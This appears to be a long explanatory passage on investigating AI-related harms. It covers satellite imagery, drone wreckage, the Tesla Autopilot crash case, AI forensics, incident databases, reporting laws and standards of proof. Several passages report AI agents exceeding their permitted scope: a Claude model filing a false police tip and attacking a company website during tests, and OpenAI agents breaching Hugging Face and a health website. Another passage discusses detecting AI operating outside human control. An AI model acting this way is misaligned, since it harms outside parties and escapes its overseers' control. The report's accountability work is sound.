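The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Planet Labs, a Californian supplier of satellite images, normally released high-resolution images within hours. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the company introduced a 96-hour delay for images of the Middle East in March and extended it to two weeks within days. Shakil (2026) reported that on 4 April the company told customers it would withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely, because the US government had asked all suppliers to do so. KeepTrack (2026) stresses that this was a request, not an order, and that it applied to images taken since 9 March. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution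 of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that the area included all of Iran and the Gulf states.

Officials feared that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets. But Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises an opinion piece in The New York Times, says the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Vantor, the other big American supplier, had begun limiting access earlier and described this as its own policy. Early in the war, satellite images had helped journalists document what US strikes did to civilian sites, and investigators of the Minab school strike also used them. The images had also shown more damage to US bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged.

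*The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post got around the restrictions. Its reporters worked out the locations of 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media, then checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2. They counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed buildings and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. Iran had reason to publish images of successful attacks but not of misses, so the figure is a useful minimum but cannot show how often Iranian attacks succeeded. Sentinel-2 also has 10-metre pixels, which can confirm that a hangar burned but not that a radar dish lost a panel.

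In July Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, which show destruction at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). Investigators therefore got much of the evidence, but late. The delay mattered because a journalist who sees a crater in March can look for witnesses and fragments while they are still there. Militarnyi described Planet's access to the region as only partly restored in late November.

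A former US official quoted by Militarnyi doubted that the restrictions worked, because Chinese and other suppliers quickly offered images of the same places. Outsiders could in principle buy those images, but would then depend on a company that answers to a different government. Such control has older precedents. In 2001 the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of Afghanistan, and until 2020 a US rule kept American companies from selling detailed images of Israel.

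### Identifying a weapon from its remains

Wreckage can often identify the weapon, as the rocket fragments at Barisha did. Investigators photograph each piece where it lies, with a ruler beside it, because a fragment that someone has moved is weaker evidence of where it landed. They then compare bolt patterns, fins and wiring with reference photographs, and look for markings. Many American parts carry a five-character code for the manufacturer, and sometimes a contract number and a date.

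To trace a part, an investigator sends its serial number to the manufacturer and asks who bought it, then asks the buyer the same question. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined Iranian-made drones recovered in Ukraine and found components from more than 70 manufacturers. Companies based in the United States supplied 82 per cent of the components. A trace often ends at a distributor that keeps poor records or will not answer. It shows where a part came from, but several sales may separate that source from whoever launched the weapon.

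Some recovered drones contain processors designed to run AI. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and cameras. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself.

The chip alone is weak evidence that a drone selects its own targets. It can also compare the ground below with stored pictures so that the drone can navigate without GPS, or keep the camera on a vehicle that a human has already chosen. If every drone that selects its own targets had such a chip, and 40 per cent of other drones did too, finding one would give a likelihood ratio of only 2.5.

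The drone's memory may hold better evidence. Investigators copy it before switching the drone on, because starting up can overwrite data. A trained model stored there would show what the drone could detect, such as tanks and trucks. A settings file might show whether the drone needed a human's permission to attack, and a flight log might show whether a human gave it. Often investigators have only the chip to examine, because explosions or fire have destroyed the data or encryption has made it unreadable.

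### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a panel of experts monitoring the UN arms embargo on Libya reported that, a year earlier, drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, and called it a lethal autonomous weapon. It said that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to a human.

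The panel's report did not establish that a drone had attacked people on its own, though news outlets soon reported that this might have happened for the first time. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do, and "remotely engaged" could equally mean that a person was steering. The panel also listed the Kargu-2 with other drones and did not identify any particular attack by an autonomous Kargu-2 or any victim of one.

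Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons researcher, helped spread the story with an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but he was more careful than many headline writers. In his title, he asked whether a "flying killer robot" had been used in Libya and answered "Quite possibly". In June 2021 the chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said the Kargu-2 could not select a target and attack unless a human pressed a button. STM had a motive to say this because it faced accusations that the drone had killed without human control. But it also had a motive to exaggerate the drone's autonomy and machine learning in its earlier marketing, which promoted both.

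No public log, control-station recording or first-hand account settles whether a person or the software chose the Kargu-2's target. Wreckage could prove that the drone had reached Libya, which was what the panel needed to show a breach of the embargo, but the explosion would leave the same remains however the target was chosen. A record of radio jamming would be better evidence. If the link was down and the drone still followed a truck round a corner and hit it, nobody was steering at that moment, though a soldier might have picked out the truck before the link failed.

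Satellite images and wreckage show only how a chain of events ended, as the wounds at Barisha did. To learn what happened earlier, investigators need a device that recorded what its software was doing.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

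After a serious crash, a Tesla gathers data from its sensors and software into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. The company can turn the snapshot into an augmented video, which shows what the car detected and what commands its software gave. Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and the plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what followed.

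Tesla produced footage from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. It had searched its servers by the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer and by the trip number, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

A copy of the snapshot was still in the car's computers, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept. The plaintiffs obtained the computers in August 2024 and inspected them with Tesla that October. Tesla extracted more log data but still no snapshot. The plaintiffs then gave the data to their own experts, who recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted that the file had been on its servers throughout.

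Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) credits an anonymous hacker with a role in recovering the crash data. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer with no direct knowledge of the case, explained that a Tesla "phones home" after a crash, sending data to the company. An expert who knows this can look for evidence of the transfer, even if the company says it received nothing.

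The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately concealing evidence. They alleged that someone had tried to delete the file from the company's servers and that Tesla had persuaded a police investigator not to request the data. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. She refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but not enough evidence that it had withheld or tried to destroy data on purpose, and ordered it to pay the costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot. The plaintiffs now had the evidence, three months before trial.

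A company may say "we have no such data" because it searched honestly but carelessly, or because it is deliberately hiding the data. Outsiders can't easily tell which, but they can ask which systems the company searched, which identifiers it used, and whether a second copy exists. In the Model S case, a second copy existed because the computer was inside the car, which had crashed on a public road. An insurer's prediction normally stays on computers that police won't collect, so the daughter of the 81-year-old woman has no similar source of evidence.

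The plaintiffs said the recovered logs would prove that the car's radar had detected the parked SUV from more than 350 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, that is nearly four seconds before impact. Such a detection would make it harder to argue that the system had no means of detecting the SUV, though it would not show that the system recognised the danger.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from the company and $200 million in punitive damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it had made an honest mistake about the evidence. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Bloom had upheld the award, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it.

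Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief in July asking for reversal. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese portal ifeng's *Three State Attorneys General Ask Court to Overturn Verdict* (2026). A reversal on these legal grounds would not make the recovered data less reliable as evidence of what the car did.

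The jury's 33 per cent is a judgement about responsibility, which cannot be read from a log. Tesla had argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the car's speed. Device data can also show that the software was not at fault. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, US safety investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

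### Collecting evidence from an AI system

Investigators have decades of experience with recording devices from aircraft and car crashes, but much less with chatbots and AI agents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a four-phase procedure: collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting the findings. What investigators can do in each phase depends on their access to evidence.

| Access | What they can collect | What they can report |
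|---|---|---|
| Full (white-box) | The model's weights, training data and training records, as well as logs of its use | A detailed causal account that others can reproduce |
| Partial (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents, settings and records of an agent's actions | A probable cause and a partial reconstruction |
| None (black-box) | Inputs, outputs, timing and the version the provider names | Behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

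Even full access may not reveal what caused an incident. Methods that trace an answer to particular training examples are approximate in large models, and other experts may find the results hard to reproduce. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn against assuming that an attacker caused every incident, since a model can work as designed and still produce a harmful answer.

They rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear, starting with the shortest-lived.

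1. The processor's working memory, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The full text given to the model, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents.
3. Messages in transit between the model and other systems.
4. The memory of the computer that runs the surrounding software.
5. Logs of requests and answers.
6. The database from which the system retrieves documents.
7. Saved records of an agent's actions and its stored memory.
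8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer trained the model.

Investigators should first save the evidence within their reach that will disappear soonest. A chatbot user who received dangerous advice should save the conversation, the time and the model's name before complaining to the company. A hospital that runs someone else's model should copy the logs and the document database before anyone updates them. Evidence from the first three layers usually survives only if somebody was recording it before the incident.

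The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, which makes the fifth layer more likely to exist when an investigator asks for it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the procedure as a scaffold and have not tested it on a collection of real investigations.

### Searching for AI incidents in public data

Investigators with no access to a system can still look for traces it leaves in public. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such traces could reveal AI systems operating outside human control. It draws on research from several fields and interviews with 14 specialists, including people who investigate cyberattacks, nuclear programmes and human rights abuses.

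They list 12 possible traces and rate each for feasibility and value. They rate five as highly valuable, but only two of those as highly feasible to monitor. One is published conversations in which a system deceives users or refuses to comply. The other is output that doesn't fit the task, such as when an agent does far more than anyone asked. Signs that a system is copying itself to other computers would be very valuable, but outsiders have little chance of finding them without a regulator's powers.

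Overall, they conclude that public sources can reveal anomalies, but that outsiders who rely on them alone could not spot a loss of control as it happens or be very sure of it. The most revealing traces are often in private data, such as companies' internal logs and measurements of what a model is doing. Serious incidents may still leave public traces, and a system that damages a public service may be very visible. As systems move from cloud services to computers that their owners run themselves, outsiders have fewer external traces to look for.

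The experts were most confident in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. Bollinger and colleagues say at one point that outsiders can do this without privileged access, but later acknowledge that cloud providers and model vendors are the ones who can see the traces. A researcher might notice that a public website contacts an AI service, but would rarely see which account made the request or what the model answered. The paper therefore recommends agreements under which infrastructure companies share data with independent monitors.

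The researchers have not validated their methods on confirmed cases of loss of control, because they knew of none. Private data is also useful only if someone examines it in time, and OpenAI noticed its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face a week late.

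## AI incident databases and mandatory reports

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police had this evidence but did not know that an AI had sent the tip until Anthropic reported it about two months later. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

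Several public databases record events in which AI systems reportedly caused harm, and some governments now require companies to report such events. Outsiders can use these databases and reports to find cases they would otherwise miss, but only if someone realises that an AI was involved and says so.

### From event to entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an event and a database entry. Any of them could keep the invented case of the 81-year-old woman out of a database.

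1. *Detection.* Someone has to notice the harm. Her daughter noticed a fall, but a patient who merely recovers more slowly at home may never learn that a longer stay would have helped.
2. *Attribution.* Someone has to link the harm to AI. The insurer's letter did not mention the model.
3. *Recording.* A record has to exist and survive. The medical chart describes the fall but not the prediction.
4. *Disclosure.* The record has to reach someone who will report it, such as a journalist or a lawyer.
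5. *Capture.* The database has to pick up the report, which is less likely if it appears only in a small local newspaper.
6. *Scope.* The event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

The Philadelphia tip failed at the second filter. The police had a record of it but no reason to think of AI.

Losses compound across the six filters. If half of all wrongly ended nursing stays pass each filter, only 1 in 64 reaches the database. If 90 per cent of robotaxi crashes pass each filter, 53 per cent reach it. If the database then held equal numbers of the two, wrongly ended stays would actually have been 34 times as common as crashes.

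Incident databases are especially likely to miss harms that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three databases. It warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report. Every account in the study came from a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from a child.

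### How the databases choose

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to send in reports, mostly news articles. By the first half of 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, and just 123 named contributors had supplied 84 per cent of them. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask five questions:

- Was there a specific event?
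- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause the event?
- Was there harm or a credible near miss?
- Is the evidence adequate?

To answer the third question, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near miss, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. Neither does a model that fails a laboratory test.

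Editors add later articles and lawsuits about an event to its existing entry, which prevents double counting. But entries can differ greatly in how much harm they cover. One entry covers Discord's moderation software, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly, while another covers a delivery robot's collision with a bus shelter in Chicago.

The AI Incident Database records allegations without determining whether they are true, so its titles often include words like "reportedly" and "allegedly". An entry is a good way to find the original reports but adds no evidence to them.

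The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort AI-related events into *incidents* (where AI led to harm), *hazards* (where it plausibly could) and everything else. The monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, so later articles about it are likely to appear as separate events.

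This catches many more events, but includes some that few people would call incidents. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years as hazards.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent project with a broader scope than the AIID. The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's entries by type and severity of harm, and adds no events of its own.

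| Database | Source | What it includes | Who decides | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions, mostly news articles | Specific events of alleged harm or near harm | Human editors | About 1,600 incidents (August 2026) |
| AIAAIC | News, legal and regulatory reports | Incidents and controversies, including simpler automation | Human editors | Well over 1,000 entries |
| OECD monitor | Automated news feed | Actual and plausible future harm | Language models | About 18,900 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
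| MIT tracker | AIID | AIID's incidents, with added labels | A language model adds the labels | 1,600, all from the AIID |

The labels are less certain than the charts based on them suggest. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a precise score, but if experts disagree this much, a model can't be expected to settle which incidents were severe. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* calls the trends in its data indicative and says they need further checking.

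### Overlap and gaps

A bigger database does not necessarily contain more cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The much smaller AI Incident Database (AIID) had 12 matching entries, six of them about individual people.

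The databases also draw heavily on the same news coverage, so an event may appear in all four only because one newspaper covered it. Their shared sources also make them a poor basis for capture–recapture, which works best with independent lists.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed 9,705 news articles from three databases and cautions that they document what companies, courts, regulators and journalists make visible. Well-known companies are more visible than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) found that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Google's owner, Alphabet. OpenAI's products have very many users, so the number of incidents can't show whether they are more dangerous than other companies' products.

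Incident databases also contain few reports from Africa. Iradukunda (2026) calculates in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* that African countries accounted for about 1.3 per cent of the OECD monitor's incidents and 4.2 per cent of the AIID's between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. Lower use of AI may explain part of the gap, but few organisations in Africa monitor AI harms.

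An editor's interest in one place can raise the number of incidents recorded there. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. Atherton had noticed manipulated videos around an election there and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A similar search for Nigeria would probably raise its count too.

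### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The number of reported incidents is the product of three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

Suppose use of a system triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and people become 1.5 times as likely to report harm when it occurs. The number of reports then rises by a factor of 3 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, even though each use is safer.

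The AIID's count rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures relayed by RockCyber. Nobody can turn this 55 per cent increase into a rate without knowing how much AI use grew. The counts also change after publication, because editors keep adding old events. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its figures may differ from the latest ones in the database, even for past years.

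Changes in reporting can raise or lower the number of recorded incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI produces more reports, while journalists may stop covering failures that have become routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. If so, the number of recorded incidents could stay flat while harm grows.

The OECD tries to adjust for media attention by dividing incidents by all AI news events. According to the OECD's website, this share has fallen. But the share isn't a rate of harm, because a year with many product launches would lower it even if AI systems hurt as many people as before.

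The data on self-driving cars are better. Mengesha and colleagues took 537 US crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 from NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reports nearly doubled, but the estimated rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles.

The 2025 mileage is the weakest part of the calculation because no public source gives it directly. The estimate averages two extrapolations from the miles driven by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, whose share of the total could be 49 or 68 per cent, depending on the source. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 with the lower share and about 7.5 with the higher one, both below the 2024 rate. But NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most minor crashes in June 2025, which would have lowered the 2025 rate even if driving had not become safer.

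For chatbots, almost all of the data come from an operator. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million (60 per cent). For 2025, they estimated 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses (33 per cent), so the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while the rate fell. They assumed that OpenAI's published figures applied to every company's chatbot. The fall in the rate also depends on OpenAI's grading of its own models in conversations it chose because they were difficult, so the true rates in ordinary conversations may be much lower.

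The AI Incident Database could not have replaced those figures. A language model's count of the harms described in the database's matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries about whole platforms accounted for nearly all of the increase.

### How reports can still raise a signal

Drug regulators have a partial solution to the missing denominator. They compare the kinds of problem reported for one product with the kinds reported for others. For example, if some surgeons report that a navigation device showed their instruments in the wrong place inside a patient's head, a regulator could check whether such errors make up a larger share of the reports for that device than for other devices.

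| | Wrong location | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This device | a = 30 | b = 70 | 100 |
| Similar devices | c = 50 | d = 950 | 1,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is the share of this device's reports that mention the problem, divided by the same share for the other devices:

[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = [30/100] / [50/1,000] = 6

Wrong locations make up six times as large a share of this device's reports as of other devices' reports. In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues, who studied British drug reports, proposed investigating when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation.

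The ratio can be calculated without knowing the number of operations. If the device becomes twice as popular and every kind of report doubles, the first row becomes 60 and 140 and the ratio stays at 6. But if news coverage prompts surgeons to report only wrong locations, and those reports triple, the ratio rises to more than 11 even though the device has not changed. The ratio can also hide a danger. If 500 complaints about a faulty screen arrive, wrong locations make up only 30 of 600 reports and the ratio drops to 1. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it cannot prove that the device caused harm.

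### The TruDi navigation system

Acclarent's TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use in sinus operations, had been on the market for about three years when the company added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight unconfirmed reports about the device before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events afterwards.

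Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. If the chance of a report per operation stayed the same, surgeons would have had to use TruDi about nine times as often to account for the increase. They might have, since a product can spread quickly in its first years, but the number of operations before and after the change is not public. Lawsuits and publicity could also have prompted more reports.

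Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in late 2023 according to Patsnap, disputes that the AI is to blame. In Ground News' summary of the coverage, the company says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that "no credible evidence" links the AI to injuries. The first claim is correct. A report that names the device is evidence that it was involved, but doesn't establish that the algorithm gave a wrong location or that a surgeon relied on it.

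The proportional reporting ratio could help here, because growth in sales should not by itself change the mix of problems. If wrong locations appeared in 1 of the 8 earlier reports and 40 of the 100 later ones, the ratio would be 3.2, but chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about one time in eight. Eight reports are too few to establish what was normal before the AI, so similar devices without AI would make a better comparison.

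The device's logs could provide stronger evidence. If they survive, investigators could compare the position TruDi displayed with a scan of the injury, then run the same data through the older software.

The case also shows that incidents can take years to enter a database. One patient alleges that TruDi contributed to a stroke during an operation on 19 May 2023, but the AIID did not add the event until mid-2026.

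### Who has to report

The FDA has records about TruDi partly because US law requires medical device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Few AI systems outside medicine are subject to a similar requirement. The table compares four of the main schemes.

| Scheme | Who decides that an event counts | Deadline | What the public sees | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
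| US crash reports for automated driving | The company, using fixed criteria | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for others | Individual reports, with some details withheld | NHTSA can investigate and fine |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, once a link to the AI is reasonably likely | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure | No duty to publish reports | National authorities |
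| California's SB 53 | The developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 | A state emergency office and the attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports | A state oversight office and the attorney general |

The crash rules leave companies the least room for judgement. A company must report a crash if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash had a listed consequence, such as an inflated airbag or an injured pedestrian. The company doesn't have to decide whether the software was at fault. Outsiders can therefore use these reports to calculate a crash rate if they know the mileage.

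The EU's rules cover many more kinds of system, but they require the provider to judge whether its own AI probably contributed to an incident. The rules also apply to the most powerful general-purpose models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which developers would report the chain of events and a root cause analysis. With such a report, an investigator could answer most questions about the AI's contribution. But Mengesha and colleagues note that reports go to different authorities, and no rule requires those authorities to combine or publish them.

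The laws in California and New York apply to a handful of companies and to extreme events. Under California's SB 53, these events include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

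Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits could matter more than a short deadline, because an auditor with access to internal records might find an event that a company left out of its reports, which a regulator that receives only those reports may never learn about.

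More reporting rules may soon follow. According to an entry in the OECD's monitor, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that would require rapid incident reports after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website in June 2026. In the United States, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting.

### Why companies say little voluntarily

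McGregor (2026), who founded the AIID, concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies and governments have not shared incidents as he had hoped. He mainly blames liability. An engineer's honest account of how a chatbot hurt someone could prevent the next case, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also obtain it and show it to a jury. Aviation avoids some of this problem by treating a first failure as something to learn from rather than punish.

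McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as hacked AI systems, because companies already share information about software vulnerabilities. He advises companies to let their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Doing so might make products safer but leave outsiders with even fewer documents that explain what went wrong.

### The unreported tip

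None of the schemes in the table would clearly have required Anthropic to report the Philadelphia tip. The message landed in a spam folder, and the incident caused no deaths or infrastructure failures and was far from a catastrophe. Anthropic described the overall impact of Claude's actions as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

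A 72-hour deadline would probably have made little difference, because such deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident or decides that one has occurred. Finding an incident can require searching a huge number of records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an earlier disclosure about models that reached the open internet during tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. That company could have noticed the attack in its own logs, but Anthropic held the transcripts that identified the attacker.

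Recipients can still make such cases easier to reconstruct by keeping suspicious messages, along with the time each one arrived and the network address it came from. If the police had deleted the tip before Anthropic contacted them, they would have had no copy to compare with Anthropic's account.

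## Standards of proof and how to combine sources

In the Philadelphia case, the company told the police what its model had done. Outsiders more often have a relative's account, a leaked memo and a few test results, none of which is conclusive alone. They have to decide how sure they must be before making an accusation, and how much each new source adds.

### Four standards

A *standard of proof* is the degree of certainty a body requires before it states a finding.

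| Standard | Who uses it | What a finding permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Most UN fact-finding missions, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) for arrest warrants | A public report that a violation appears to have happened, a further investigation, or an arrest |
| Balance of probabilities | Civil courts and a few UN missions | Compensation |
| Clear and convincing evidence | US courts, for more serious civil questions | Punitive damages or a finding of fraud, for example |
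| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal courts | Conviction and punishment |

The balance of probabilities is the only standard of proof with an agreed number, which is anything above 50 per cent. In a survey that the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982, US federal judges on average put clear and convincing evidence at about 75 per cent and beyond reasonable doubt at about 90 per cent.

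A jury may have to apply two standards of proof in one trial. Florida law allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence, while compensation requires only that the claim is more likely true than not. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* therefore had to be surer that Tesla deserved punishment than that it owed the victims compensation.

The UN standard is not expressed as a percentage, though lawyers usually place it below the balance of probabilities. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, explains in its guidance that commissions of inquiry do not use the criminal standard because they do not establish guilt as courts do. The 2013 commission on North Korea required a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that something had happened. This test covers the kind of evidence as well as the degree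 of certainty, so a single dramatic account that doesn't fit any other material would fail it.

The name of a standard of proof can be misleading, so it is safer to read how the investigating body defines it. For example, OHCHR lists the 2010 mission on Israel's attacks on an aid flotilla under "balance of probabilities", but the mission's members said they had to feel "sure of their conclusions", which is closer to the criminal standard.

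Investigators can also use their wording to show which statements meet the standard. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), which covers Iran's enforcement of its headscarf laws, says facial recognition software was "reportedly" installed at the gate of a Tehran university. The investigators were more definite about Nazer, an app through which police and approved citizens report unveiled women in vehicles, because they had obtained a copy. They could explain that filing a report in the app flags the car to the police and sends its owner a text message.

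### Why the threshold depends on the consequences

Suppose a regulator thinks an accusation against an AI system has probability p of being true. Acting on a false accusation has a cost F, and ignoring a true one has a cost M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

The right threshold therefore depends on how the two mistakes compare.

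- *Opening an inquiry.* If missing a real fault is nine times as bad as holding a pointless inquiry, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent.
- *Suspending a system.* If leaving a harmful system running is twice as bad as suspending a harmless one, the threshold is 33 per cent.
- *Paying damages.* If wrongly taking money from a company is as bad as wrongly denying it to a victim, the threshold is 50 per cent.
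- *Convicting a person.* The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 91 per cent, close to the judges' average.

Suspension is the hardest of these to generalise about. An insurer can switch off its prediction model for a month and have reviewers read the charts instead. If a hospital switches off a working sepsis alarm, patients may die, so it should want better evidence than the insurer before doing so.

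The ICC's standard of proof rises as a case against a suspect proceeds. Judges need reasonable grounds to believe for an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Aksenova and Bergsmo note that criminal trials deal strictly with individual responsibility, while fact-finding missions outside criminal justice have various aims. A mission's finding can justify a trial even if the trial may end in acquittal.

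A threshold also applies to a single claim, and an accusation usually combines several. In the invented case of the 81-year-old woman, suppose her daughter is 60 per cent sure that the insurer used a model, and 70 per cent sure that, if it did, the model changed the decision. Each figure is above 50 per cent, but the probability that both claims are true is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. Courts commonly consider each element of a case separately, so she might win with an account that is more likely false than true. A journalist who plans to publish the whole account should multiply the probabilities first.

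### Preserving what is online

Evidence can't meet a high standard of proof if nobody can show that it is genuine. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, first published in 2020, covers material that anyone can find on the internet. It divides the work into six phases, which investigators may repeat many times: searching, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis.

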